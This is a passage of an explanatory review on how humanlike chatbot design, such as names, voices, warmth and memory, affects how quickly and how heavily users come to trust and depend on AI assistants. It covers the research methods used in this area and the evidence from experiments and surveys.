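# Humanlike AI design and how fast users come to depend on it

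## What humanlike design is and what it means to depend on an AI

Humanlike design means giving a machine features that suggest a person. Developers choose how much of it to use, and they can often release the same system with or without it. Suppose a pharmacy chain builds two versions of a website assistant that answers questions about prescriptions. Both use the same records and make the same mistakes. In the plain version, a customer types a question into a box and gets back a line of text, such as "Ready after 3 pm, take with food." In the humanlike version, the assistant is named Maya and has a drawn face and a soft voice. It opens with "Hi again, I hope your back is better", gives the same collection time and advice about food, and then asks how the customer has been sleeping.

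Maya's customers may come to depend on the assistant sooner than the others, more heavily in the end, both, or neither. A study can find faster dependence without heavier dependence, or the reverse. Researchers use the key terms inconsistently. Some use "anthropomorphic" to describe the product, while others use it for the customer's impression of the product. "Dependence" covers everything from checking a dose with a chatbot every day to grieving when a chatbot's memory disappears.

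### Kinds of humanlike cue

A humanlike cue is a single design feature that suggests a person. Cues of appearance and name include a face, a photograph, a robot's body and a human first name. Voice is another kind of cue. Wording cues include the word "I" and emotional language such as "I'm so sorry to hear that". Social cues include warmth, small talk, follow-up questions and self-disclosure, in which the assistant appears to share something about itself. Memory is also a cue, and it lets Maya bring up last month's back pain.

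No chatbot is entirely free of social cues. *Designing Personality-Adaptive Conversational Agents for Mental Health Care* lists avatars, names, voices and gestures, but also counts conversation in ordinary language as one of the strongest cues. So a "plain" chatbot in an experiment is nearly always just less humanlike than the version it is compared with.

Humanlike wording is especially hard to remove. In *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026) read 2,000 logged ChatGPT replies, plus several older OpenAI models' answers to 100 prompts written to elicit humanlike language. They found 17 humanlike behaviours and sorted them into five groups: simulated inner experience ("I think"), social framing ("I apologize for the confusion"), autonomy ("I made several changes"), identity, and emotion ("Glad you enjoyed it!"). They defined humanlike behaviour broadly, counting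 refusals that open with "As an AI language model, I cannot" and any reply that displays reasoning. A developer could easily remove cheerful exclamations, but could hardly remove displays of reasoning without making the product useless.

Memory is listed separately because it changes what kind of relationship a user can imagine having with an AI. Television viewers have long felt close to presenters who do not know they exist, and psychologists call such one-sided bonds parasocial. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* that conversational AI differs because it responds in real time, adapts to the individual and remembers earlier exchanges, so the bond feels mutual.

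### The design and the user's response to it

Anthropomorphism is the user's attribution of human qualities to a machine. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, argue that researchers on robots have routinely confused it with how humanlike the design is. Their example is a robot with eyes that backs away when a person approaches. One observer sees fear, another sees good manners, and an engineer who knows that the eyes are for show may see neither.

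People often see humanlike qualities in systems designed to seem human. But they also attribute intentions and personalities to ordinary computers that weren't designed to look human, and some humanlike designs don't have this effect because their cues are incomplete or clash. Different cues can also prompt different attributions. Phillips and de Visser describe earlier work in which robots' faces led people to credit them with feelings and a moral sense, while arms and legs led people to credit them with physical abilities.

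The distinction limits what a study can show. If researchers randomly assign half their participants to Maya and half to the plain box, a difference in dependence beyond what chance would produce comes from the design. If they survey existing users and find that those who consider their chatbot most humanlike also use it most, the design may play no part in this. Heavy use may lead people to see a chatbot as humanlike, loneliness may cause both the use and the perception, and users have their own reasons for calling a chatbot humanlike.

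### Why the cues might work

In the oldest account, the user supplies most of what makes a program seem human. Between 1964 and 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, usually described as the first chatbot. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes how the program scanned each typed sentence for keywords, took the highest-ranking one, and applied one rule to split the sentence and another to reassemble the pieces. Given "It seems that you hate me", it matched the pattern "you … me", kept the word in between, and printed "What makes you think I hate you". When it found no keyword, it printed a stock remark or returned to something the user had typed earlier.

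Weizenbaum gave ELIZA the part of a psychotherapist because a therapist is free to appear ignorant. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. Users made the same assumption about ELIZA. They credited the program with knowledge and insight, which preserved their sense of being heard, and Weizenbaum stressed that they supplied all of this themselves. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* describes users who wanted to be alone with it. ELIZA had no face or voice, but it said "I", expressed sympathy and kept asking follow-up questions. The case suggests that wording and social behaviour can affect users strongly even without a humanlike appearance.

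In the 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University argued that people automatically apply social rules to computers, even though they know the machine does not warrant it. Researchers call this the "computers are social actors" (CASA) account. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes the account's best-known experiment, which concerned politeness. A computer presented students with 20 facts about American culture, tested them, and then displayed praise for its own teaching. The students rated the computer's performance either on the same machine or on an identical one in the next room. Ratings averaged 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other, as though the students were being polite to the computer that had taught them. The experimenters had removed every humanlike cue they could; the text on screen used "this computer" and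 never "I". *Mobile Health Interventions* reports that in interviews afterwards, participants denied having been polite.

Reeves and Nass used evolution to explain why people treat computers socially. For nearly all of human history, only living creatures, mostly other people, behaved socially, so the human brain has no separate way of handling a machine that does. In 2000, Nass and Moon reviewed a decade of studies of this behavior and concluded that anthropomorphism could not explain the results, because people can treat a computer socially without thinking it is humanlike.

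The original politeness study had ten people per group. When Heyselaar repeated the procedure with 132 participants, both averages were 5.7. She suggests that the effect occurs with new technology and fades as a device becomes familiar. That may be right, but the original result could have been a fluke of its small sample. She also notes that participants today may assume that all computers share data, and so may have been polite on both machines.

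A second Stanford experiment is more relevant to dependence because it measured what people did with a computer's advice. Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, had 56 students rank 12 items by their value for surviving in a desert, discuss each item with a computer, and rank them again. The program based its ranking on the student's (an item the student put second, it put fifth), so everyone faced the same amount of disagreement. Some students were told that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer. They felt more like a team with it, judged its information to be better, and moved their final rankings closer to its suggestions. Other students were told only that they and the computer both belonged to the "blue team", and this label had no effect. The result is only a hint about Maya, because a team label is not a human name, but it suggests that having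 a shared stake with a machine may influence people more than the machine's label does.

In 2007, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo offered a third account, this one of anthropomorphism itself, to explain why it varies so much. Their theory has three factors. The first is people's knowledge of humans, which they apply to a machine when one of its features, such as a face or a voice, brings that knowledge to mind. The second is the need to predict and control their surroundings. *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* describes a study in which people anthropomorphised gadgets more when the gadgets behaved unpredictably. The third is the need for company, which is stronger in people who lack connection to others.

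The designer fully controls only the first factor. The need for company depends on the user, and the need to predict depends partly on how erratic the system is. The theory therefore predicts that the same cue will work strongly on some users and hardly at all on others, whereas the Stanford account predicts that nearly everyone will respond from the first minute. Neither explains dependence. Chen and colleagues point out that the Stanford work explains why people respond socially to a machine, but not why some of them cannot do without it months later.

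### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude in which the user expects the AI to serve their goals in a situation where it might not. Reliance is behaviour, such as acting on an AI's output or handing it a task. *Trust in automation*, a much-cited 2004 review by Lee and See, treats trust as guiding reliance, especially when a system is too complex for its users to understand completely. Trust does not determine reliance, however, because someone can trust a system and not use it, or use a system they don't trust.

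Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a 12-item Trust in Automation Scale and a three-item short form, whose scores predict how far people *intend* to rely on a system. Researchers can also measure trust through behaviour, using the trust game from economics. A player receives some money and may send part of it to a partner. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, and the partner decides how much to return. The more the player sends, the more he or she relies on the partner's goodwill. When the partner is an AI, the game measures trust by how much money the player will risk, but it does not show whether the player would take the AI's advice about a diagnosis or a tax form.

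In the standard two-step method for measuring reliance on advice, the user gives an answer, then sees the AI's answer and gives a final one. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this method in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. The first answer is essential because a user who ends up agreeing with the AI may have agreed all along. Researchers therefore look at how often users switch to the AI's answer after initially disagreeing with it.

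The switch rate also doesn't distinguish between switching to a right answer and switching to a wrong one. Suppose two users each disagree with the AI on ten cases, of which the AI has six right and four wrong. One user switches on all six right answers and one wrong one. The other switches on three right answers and all four wrong ones. Both have a switch rate of seven in ten, but the second user accepted every error. Accepting an AI's output when it is wrong is called over-reliance. To detect it, researchers have to know the right answers and include cases where the AI fails. Raees and Papangelis add that most studies score each decision on its own, and that few examine how reliance develops over time.

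Outside the laboratory, researchers often use the amount of use as a proxy for dependence because it is easy to log, though it is hard to interpret. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) questioned 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. The 74 who considered themselves dependent typically used a chatbot several times a day, while the others typically did so several times a week. The groups did not differ in how long each session lasted or how long ago they had first used a chatbot. Total hours per month would blur the difference in frequency because they also depend on session length.

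### Emotional dependence

Emotional dependence means needing the AI for comfort or company, and it is clearest when access ends. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) explains it through attachment theory, which deals with children's ties to their parents and adults' ties to each other. People seek closeness to whoever makes them feel safe when they are distressed, and the pain of losing that figure is comparable to bereavement. On this view, people can form such a tie to an AI when they are unhappy, have little human company, and find its replies supportive.

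Chen and colleagues interviewed 52 people in China who had an emotional relationship with an AI, 35 of whom called it romantic. Thirty-three interviewees described distress when the AI was unavailable or lost its memory of them, and some spoke of grief after a reset wiped their shared history. Because the researchers recruited people with such bonds, the interviews show what emotional dependence looks like but don't measure how common it is. The researchers used the interviews to build a 20-item questionnaire with four components, one of which is separation anxiety, and tested it on 673 users.

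*How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines withdrawal as unpleasant feelings when an activity stops or is suddenly reduced. Researchers usually ask people how they would feel without the AI, but people then have to predict their feelings. It is better to observe withdrawal after someone has taken the AI away.

### Why questionnaires and behaviour disagree

In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed studies that had measured both trust in automation and actual reliance on it, which they call "dependence". They found that the average correlation between the two across people was quite low.

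How much people rely on an AI depends partly on things that don't affect how much they trust it. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students described AI as bad at mathematics and prone to making things up, but used it anyway because there was nobody else to ask at two in the morning. They trusted human experts more but relied on them less, because experts were socially harder to approach.

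It also matters when users are asked about their trust. A general trust rating averages over many encounters, but users decide whether to rely on an AI one answer at a time. Earlier studies found that a person's overall propensity to trust did not predict reliance. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) therefore compares the trust a user reports after one problem with whether that user relies on the AI in the next.

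People may also understand a question differently from the researchers who wrote it. The 74 self-described dependents in the survey by Milton and colleagues scored, on average, on the "disagree" side of every dependence scale. Only five of them used chatbots for companionship. Most seem to have meant that they delegated schoolwork, code and decisions to chatbots, whereas several of the scales measure emotional need. This difference cannot fully explain the low scores, because even for the statement "I rely too much on AI chatbots" their median answer was 2 out of 4. If the Stanford researchers were right, people are never aware of some of their social responses, so questionnaires cannot detect them.

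The gap between reported trust and actual reliance is a practical problem for humanlike design. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) describes a 2019 experiment by Kulms and Kopp in which people reported on a questionnaire that they trusted an adviser more when it looked more human. Their willingness to take its advice depended mainly on how good the advice was, and the adviser's appearance made no difference. If Kulms and Kopp had used only the questionnaire, they would have found that a human appearance increases trust, and readers could easily have assumed that it also increases reliance.

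## How to tell faster dependence from greater dependence

Suppose the pharmacy chain randomly assigns customers to the plain assistant or to Maya, and measures the percentage of answers each customer acts on without checking them elsewhere. After one day, Maya's customers score higher. They may eventually reach the same level as the other group, only sooner, or they may reach a much higher one, and the first day's scores can be identical in both cases.

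### Speed and ceiling

A curve that rises quickly and then levels off makes the difference easier to see:

D(t) = A(1 − exp(−kt))

D(t) is a user's dependence t days after first using the assistant, in the researcher's chosen units (here, unchecked answers per 100). A is the ceiling, the level at which dependence settles. k is the speed at which dependence approaches that ceiling, and exp(−kt) is the fraction of the rise that remains. That fraction starts at 1, when dependence is zero, and shrinks towards zero as dependence approaches A. When k is 0.10 a day, dependence rises each day by about a tenth of the remaining gap. It reaches 95% of the ceiling in roughly 3/k days, which is 30 days when k is 0.10 and 12 days when k is 0.25.

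This example compares three invented designs. The plain one has a ceiling of 30 and a speed of 0.10. Humanlike features raise only the speed in Design X, to 0.25, and only the ceiling in Design Y, to 69.7.

| | Plain (A = 30, k = 0.10) | Design X (A = 30, k = 0.25) | Design Y (A = 69.7, k = 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 2.9 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Day 7 | 15.1 | 24.8 | 35.1 |
| Day 28 | 28.2 | 30.0 | 65.5 |
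| Long run | 30 | 30 | 69.7 |

A measurement on day 1 cannot distinguish faster dependence from greater dependence. Suppose dependence at time t is A × (1 − exp(−kt)), where A is the ceiling and k is the speed. When t is small, this is close to A × k × t, so an early measurement shows little more than the product of ceiling and speed. A high ceiling with a low speed can give the same product as a low ceiling with a high speed, and more precise measurement or a larger sample would not help tell them apart.

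A second measurement in the first week might not help much either. The gap between X and the plain design grows from 3.8 units on day 1 to nearly 10 units around day 6, then starts to shrink. A researcher who stopped after six days would see a widening gap under both humanlike designs.

The two designs also differ in how much extra dependence they cause in total. If k1 is the plain design's speed and k2 is the faster one, the gap on day t is A[exp(−k1·t) − exp(−k2·t)]. The area under exp(−kt), from the first day onwards without end, is 1/k. Adding up the gap over all time therefore gives

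A(1/k1 − 1/k2) = 30 × (10 − 4) = 180 unit-days.

This total is finite, equivalent to giving every user six extra days at the full ceiling once. A customer who asks one question a day would accept fewer than two additional unchecked answers in total. A professional who asks 100 a day would accept 180, which could matter a good deal if their job is to catch an AI's errors. Under design Y, by contrast, the gap settles at 39.7 units, so the total keeps growing for as long as people use the product and reaches about 14,000 unit-days after a year.

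### The share of users affected

An average ceiling of 30 could mean that every customer leaves 30 answers in 100 unchecked, or that 30% of customers check nothing while the others check everything. Design Y's higher average could likewise mean that each customer depends on it more, or that more customers depend on it. Someone deciding whether to sell the product would want to know which.

Medical statisticians have a tool for a similar problem, the mixture cure model. They developed it for diseases in which some patients relapse and others never will. Applied to dependence, it is

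S(t) = (1 − p) + p·S1(t)

S(t) is the share of all users who have not become dependent by time t, and p is the share who ever will. S1(t) describes when those eventual dependents become dependent, by giving the fraction of them who have not yet done so at time t. S1 starts at 1 and falls towards zero, so S(t) starts at 1 and falls towards 1 − p. To use the model, a researcher must define what event counts as becoming dependent, such as the first week in which a customer checks nothing.

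Cipriani, Fiocco and colleagues (2026), in *A Multiple Imputation Approach to Distinguish Curative From Life‐Prolonging Effects*, use the model for osteosarcoma, a bone cancer that mainly affects children and young adults. A treatment may cure more patients, or it may only delay relapse in those it does not cure. The model estimates these effects separately and allows different factors to influence whether and when a patient relapses. Similarly, a humanlike cue could raise p or make S1 fall sooner. The model also suits behaviour. *A Bayesian Mixture Cure Rate Model for Estimating Short-Term and Long-Term Recidivism* applies it to released prisoners, some of whom will never return to prison.

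Short studies have the same problem here as with speed and ceiling. Suppose 20% of Maya's customers have become dependent by day 28. p could be 20%, with every susceptible customer already dependent, or 40%, with half of them still to become dependent. Yuen and Musta (2026) explain in *Testing for Sufficient Follow‐Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction* that a person who has not had the event when the study ends may be immune or may have it later, and that a study that stops too early underestimates p. They propose calling follow-up "practically" sufficient when the chance that a susceptible person has the event after the study ends is very small, for instance below 1%. If half of the remaining susceptible customers become dependent every 28 days, a study would have to run for about 186 days to meet that 1% standard.

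Early rates of drug dependence can be a poor guide to lifetime rates. In a 2011 analysis of a national survey, quoted by Drug Policy Facts, Lopez-Quintero and colleagues estimated that 15.6% of nicotine users and 14.8% of cocaine users became dependent within ten years of first use. Over a lifetime, the estimates were 67.5% for nicotine and 20.9% for cocaine. Even a ten-year comparison missed most of the difference between the two drugs, though nothing suggests that dependence on chatbots develops on this timescale.

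### Curves that dip and fall

Both equations are simplifications. D(t) can only rise, and the cure model treats dependence as a one-time event with no recovery. Real users can become less dependent when they get annoyed, catch the assistant in a mistake, or lose interest.

Trust in an automated system can rise and fall as people use it. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, describe a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant for 60 trials over three days. Trust in an automatic pump rose gradually while the pump worked and dropped sharply when it failed, on trials 26 and 40. In their own experiment, 75 people did 40 rounds of a picture-memory test with help from an automated adviser that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and rated their trust after every round. Trust changed more after the adviser failed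 than after it succeeded, and a failure reduced trust more when the participant's final answer was also wrong. Two groups measured on the same day might therefore differ only because one had seen an error that morning.

Over many rounds, though, the bumps tend to average out. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, cite earlier work in which the average person's trust stabilized with repeated use, along a curve shaped roughly like D(t). They used data from 39 people who supervised four simulated drones for 100 trials, in about an hour. They sorted people into "Bayesian decision makers", "oscillators" and "disbelievers", and as the last two names suggest, a curve of average trust describes some individuals badly.

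Their model also offers a reason why one humanlike cue might change only the speed while another changes the ceiling. Each user carries two running totals, one of credit and one of blame. A success adds an amount ws to the credit, a failure adds wf to the blame, and trust is credit divided by the sum of the two. If the machine succeeds a fraction r of the time, trust eventually settles at

r·ws / (r·ws + (1 − r)·wf)

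The user's starting totals do not appear in this formula. If Maya's friendly greeting only improves the first impression, experience eventually outweighs it and the gap closes. But if her apologies lead customers to hold mistakes against her less, wf falls and trust settles at a higher level. For a machine that is right 90% of the time, trust settles at 0.78 if a success has a weight of 20 and a failure has a weight of 50, and at 0.90 if the two weights are equal. Guo and Yang did not test humanlike cues, and their model concerns trust, not reliance. Still, it suggests researchers should look closely at what users do just after the assistant makes a mistake.

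### Reading the gap over time

With repeated measurements, the most informative thing to watch is the gap between the humanlike design and the plain one.

If the gap in dependence closes because the plain group catches up, the design probably changed only the speed. The gap can also close because the humanlike group becomes less dependent, as it might once the novelty of a talking assistant wears off, so researchers need to report both curves and not just the difference. A steady gap is good evidence that the humanlike design raises the maximum level of dependence, the share of users affected, or both, but only if both curves have flattened.

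A gap that is still widening after the first several days usually means the designs have different ceilings. Early widening is not enough to show this, because design X's gap also widened for six days. The gap may also reverse. Suppose a humanlike design has a speed of 0.25 and a ceiling of 20, because its chatter eventually puts people off. Its users are more dependent than the plain group for the first nine days and less dependent after that. A single-session experiment on this design would get the direction of the long-run effect wrong.

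### How long is long enough

The answer depends on how quickly people settle, and nobody can read that off a formula. Research on habits gives the best-known estimate. Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2010), in *How are habits formed*, asked 96 volunteers, nearly all of them postgraduates, to pick a healthy action such as eating fruit with lunch and do it daily for 12 weeks. Each day the volunteers rated how automatic the action felt, on a scale that ran from 0 to 42. The researchers then fitted a curve to each person's ratings:

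y = a − b·exp(−cx)

Here y is automaticity on day x, a is the plateau, b is the distance from the starting level to the plateau, and c is the speed. If a person starts from zero, b equals a and the equation is the same as D(t).

The median time to reach 95% of the plateau was 66 days, and individual times ranged from 18 to 254 days. The longest times are extrapolations, because the study lasted 84 days. The median describes only 39 people. Of the 96 participants, 14 dropped out, and the curve fitted well for fewer than half of the rest. Some of the others never formed a habit, and some people's scores were apparently still rising when the study ended. In *The Shape of Habits*, de Wit, Bieleke and colleagues also object that the original analysis accepted plateaus as high as 49 on a scale that stops at 42. They planned a replication with 800 people in four countries.

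Other studies of habit formation give similar figures, which call for similar caution. *Time to Form a Habit* (Singh, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 20 studies and found only four that reported how long a habit took to form. One had a median of 59 days and a range from 4 to 335, but only 23% of its participants reached the threshold for a habit. The median describes speed among the people affected, which is separate from how many were affected by the end.

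The median speed in Lally and colleagues' study was 0.042 a day. If reliance on an AI grew at that speed, users of a plain design would be only 69% of the way to their ceiling after four weeks, the length of Kirk and colleagues' trial of relationship-seeking AI. If a humanlike design doubled the speed but left the ceiling at 30, the gap between the two designs would be 7.4 units on day 14 and 6.4 on day 28. The gap would look stable, and a researcher might well conclude that the humanlike design had raised the ceiling, even though the gap would shrink to 0.7 by day 90.

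Reliance on an AI may settle much faster than the habits in Lally's study. Lally's volunteers had one chance a day to repeat the action, whereas the drone supervisors completed 100 trials in an hour. *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation* (2023) used records of actual behaviour instead of questionnaires. According to the Chen Institute's *No Magic Number for Time It Takes to Form Habits*, it found that people took about six months on average to form a gym habit, while health care workers took a few weeks to form a handwashing habit. Frequency may explain part of this difference. Someone who consults a chatbot thirty times a day may be closer to the handwashers, and someone who talks to one on lonely Sundays closer to the gymgoers. Emotional dependence might follow neither pattern. It seems safest to continue a study until the curves have visibly flattened rather than set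 its length by analogy with other habits.

### What a decisive study needs

The closest model is a study of stretching, *Effects of Circadian Cortisol on the Development of a Health Habit* (2017). Fournier, d'Arripe-Longueville and colleagues randomly assigned 48 students to do a daily stretch either on waking or before bed. They measured automaticity every day for 90 days, fitted a curve to each student's ratings and compared how long the groups took to reach 95% of the plateau. The morning group took 106 days and the evening group took 154. A researcher could compare Maya with the plain box in the same way, keeping nearly everything else in the design.

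Both averages in Fournier's study lie beyond day 90, so they depend on the curve the researchers chose, which starts slowly, steepens and then levels off. This S-shaped curve could be fitted to all 42 students who finished, while a curve that climbs fastest at the start could be fitted to 31. If dependence on an AI also starts slowly, a first-day experiment could find no difference between designs that later diverge.

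The two groups also differed in more than the time of day, because waking up is a clear prompt to stretch and the evening group had no equally clear one. The equivalent mistake with Maya would be to give her better or slower answers than the plain box. Maehigashi and Yamada (2023), in *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction*, had 100 people judge the emotions in photographs of faces. They could answer each one themselves or hand it to a partner, presented as an AI, a robot or a human. The partner's waiting time, which varied from 1 to 20 seconds, had a far stronger effect on reliance than the partner's identity. If a spoken reply takes longer than a line of text, the delay could easily hide the effect of the voice.

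The repeated measurements should be of behaviour, since trust ratings can mislead. In the same experiment, participants trusted a human partner slightly more than the AI and the robot taken together. The human partner's effect on reliance was nearly as large but narrowly missed statistical significance, so the result is weak evidence that trust and reliance respond differently. In the raw averages, participants trusted the robot least but handed it the most questions, 28% against 22% for the human and 19% for the AI. For AI advice, researchers should track over-reliance separately, since rising reliance may only show that users have learned how good the AI is.

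Finally, researchers have to account for the people who leave. Suppose Maya makes no difference, and 20 of 100 customers in each group become dependent. If 40 of Maya's other customers find her irritating and quit, an analysis of those who stayed would show that 20 of 60, or a third, are dependent under Maya, compared with a fifth under the plain design. Such an analysis can also understate Maya's effect, if the people who quit are those who have noticed that they are getting too attached.

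Statistical methods can only partly correct for people leaving a study. The standard cure model assumes that when people leave is unrelated to when they would have had the event. Cipriani and colleagues note that researchers can fill in missing values reliably when the gaps depend only on things they have recorded. When the gaps depend on the missing values themselves, both filling them in and discarding the incomplete records can bias the results. This is the case for a customer who deletes the app because she was talking to Maya every night, and the researchers would have to contact her and ask.

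## Experiments lasting a single session

Few people quit experiments that last a single session, because they don't have time to tire of the product. These experiments are also cheap, so researchers can recruit thousands of people, randomly assign them to a humanlike or a plain design, and detect small differences.

### A short chat in ten countries

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz et al., 2025) reports two studies with 3,500 people in ten countries. Each person chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o in their own language for four to five minutes about everyday topics such as food. The researchers told participants they were talking to a chatbot and instructed the chatbot not to claim a body or emotions.

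In the first study, 1,100 people all used the same version of the chatbot. Some 68% rated it somewhat or completely humanlike, and 75% rated it conscious. The researchers also asked an open question about what had made the chatbot seem human or not. People mentioned the flow of the conversation (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%), its speed (23%) and its authenticity (18%). Fewer than 0.5% brought up consciousness, a soul, morality or warmth. Apparently, many people will agree that a chatbot is conscious when a questionnaire raises the idea, but few bring it up themselves. The percentages from the open question are rough, because a language model sorted the answers, and two researchers who sorted 100 of them by hand often disagreed. Still, they suggest that even a plain chatbot keeps the qualities users notice most, as long as it converses smoothly.

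The second study varied the chatbot's presentation and sociability independently, which gave four versions (a 2 × 2 design). It had 2,400 participants, 400 each from the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. In the humanlike presentation, the chatbot had a name (Alex, or a local equivalent), a human emoji, informal language, and replies of uneven speed and length. In the plain presentation, it had a robot emoji and a uniform, neutral delivery. The sociable chatbot was warm and empathetic, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style, while the unsociable one kept to facts and the task.

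Both changes made the chatbot seem more human. On a five-point scale, humanlike presentation alone raised the rating by 0.20, sociability alone raised it by 0.18, and the two together raised it by 0.39, about the sum of their separate effects. Ratings of the chatbot's intelligence and competence did not change.

People also sent more messages to the most humanlike version than to the plainest, with a difference of 0.25 standard deviations (d = 0.25). If message counts follow a bell curve, the average user of the most humanlike version sent more messages than about 60% of those who used the plainest. This is weak evidence that people wanted to keep talking. The researchers fixed the length of the chat to within a minute, so the count mostly reflects how quickly people exchanged messages with the chatbot, and a chatbot that asks follow-up questions will get more replies.

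Trust did not rise, whether the researchers measured it by questionnaire or by behaviour in a trust game. In the game, they gave each participant 100 points worth real money and tripled whatever the participant sent to the chatbot. Participants sent almost identical amounts to the most humanlike and the plainest versions (d = 0.002).

An ordinary significance test can't show that an effect is absent, since a null result can also come from a small or noisy study. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues therefore ran an equivalence test, with d = 0.20 as the smallest difference that would matter. They could reject both the hypothesis that humanlike design raises the amount sent by at least that much and the hypothesis that it lowers it by at least that much. With about 600 people per version, the true effect probably lies between about −0.09 and +0.10. If the amounts sent had a standard deviation of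 30 points, that would be a difference of no more than 3 points in 100. A separate Bayesian analysis found the data 12 to 35 times more probable if the designs did not differ than if they did, depending on which two versions were compared.

This is good evidence that humanlike design did not make people more generous towards the chatbot after a short chat, but it is weaker evidence about reliance. The researchers told participants that the chatbot would try to maximise its own points, so those who sent money were betting that a self-interested machine would share. A customer deciding whether to take Maya's word about a dose has to judge whether Maya is right, which the game did not test. The conversations were deliberately trivial, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues warn that people seeking medical or financial advice may respond differently.

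They suggest that humanlike cues increase trust only when users also think the chatbot is competent and shares their goals. This fits the Stanford teammate experiment, in which being evaluated together with a computer changed people's behaviour but a shared team label did not. The trust game does not test the idea, because every version of the chatbot was equally competent and had the same goals.

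### Differences between countries

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that the effects of humanlike design depend on culture. Participants in different countries differed clearly in how human they found the same chatbot. In the first study, the average rating was 3.98 out of 5 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The researchers grouped the countries after seeing the results, and people in some countries may simply give higher ratings, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

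The evidence that the *design* works differently in different countries is weaker. The most humanlike version significantly raised the humanlike rating in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan. Each version had only about 100 users per country. The effect across all six countries was about 0.32 standard deviations, and a comparison of two groups of 100 would detect an effect of that size only about 60% of the time. So even if the design had worked equally well everywhere, the effect would have reached significance in only three or four of the six countries.

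Brazil and Japan differed most on the other measures. Brazilians who used humanlike versions wrote more, reported more trust, and were more willing to use the chatbot again and to see it as a friend. In Japan, the version with humanlike presentation but little sociability reduced reported trust, willingness to use the chatbot again and the sense that it could be a friend. The researchers suggest that Japanese users may have found the imitation of a person inauthentic. Some of these differences could be due to chance, because six outcomes, three humanlike versions and six countries give 108 comparisons, and about five would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The researchers call these analyses exploratory, and a larger study should repeat them before a developer designs different versions of the chatbot for Brazil and Japan.

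### Voice

A chatbot's voice has a more consistent effect on what people report than most other cues do. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), Michelle Cohn and colleagues had 2,165 American adults ask a simulated language model 20 preset questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Everyone could read the answers, and some participants also heard a synthetic voice speak them. The voice made the system seem more humanlike and the same answers seem more accurate. It did not change how trustworthy people considered the system overall, or whether they said they would check an answer elsewhere. Nobody had to act on an answer, so the experiment did not measure reliance.

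There was a strong link between how humanlike participants found the system and how trustworthy they rated it. Participants who heard the voice did not rate the system as more trustworthy than those who only read the text, so the link did not come from the voice.

*Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) used the same design to compare four generations, the youngest aged 18 to 26 and the oldest 58 to 78. The youngest group found the system less humanlike and trusted it less. But a voice increased anthropomorphism and perceived accuracy by similar amounts in every generation, so growing up with talking devices does not seem to remove the effect.

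Evidence about behaviour is older and more mixed. *Believing Anthropomorphism* describes a 2018 experiment by Torre and colleagues in which people invested more money with a system with a standard southern English accent than with one with a regional accent, such as Liverpool's. They did so only when the system gave them good returns. The experiment compared accents, not voice against text, but it suggests that a voice can matter more once a system has proved useful.

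Researchers most often cite *The Mind in the Machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014) for the claim that humanlike design increases trust. The study tested 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, some a car that could control its own steering and speed, and some the same self-driving car with a name (Iris), a gender and a recorded human voice. About six minutes into a second course, another vehicle hit the car in a crash that was almost impossible to avoid.

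Iris scored higher than the plain self-driving car on a combined measure of trust (d = 0.48). The questionnaire alone showed a smaller difference, which could easily have been chance (p = 0.14). The combined result depended on "behavioural trust", the researchers' term for how little a driver's heart rate rose after the crash and how calm the driver looked on video. A driver may stay calm for reasons other than trust, and the two measures correlated only weakly (0.28). Neither measure records whether people let the car drive.

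Participants in the plain condition also heard a voice, because the experimenter explained the car's features and described what was about to happen. Iris's recordings followed much the same script in the other condition. The experiment therefore compared explanations from the car with explanations from a person. It is reasonable evidence that a voice can make people calmer, but it does not show that they relied on the car more.

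### The word "I" and expressions of doubt

Having the system call itself "I" had little effect in Cohn's experiments. In the 2024 study, answers began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". The wording did not change how humanlike the system seemed. With "I", participants rated medication answers as more accurate and less risky but career answers as less accurate and riskier, so the ratings did not differ on average. The researchers suspect that participants stopped noticing an opening they had read 20 times.

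An AI's use of "I" matters more when it comes with an expression of confidence or doubt. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues with an adviser named ShapeBot. Reliance depended on whether ShapeBot called itself "I" or used its name, and on whether it said it thought or knew something.

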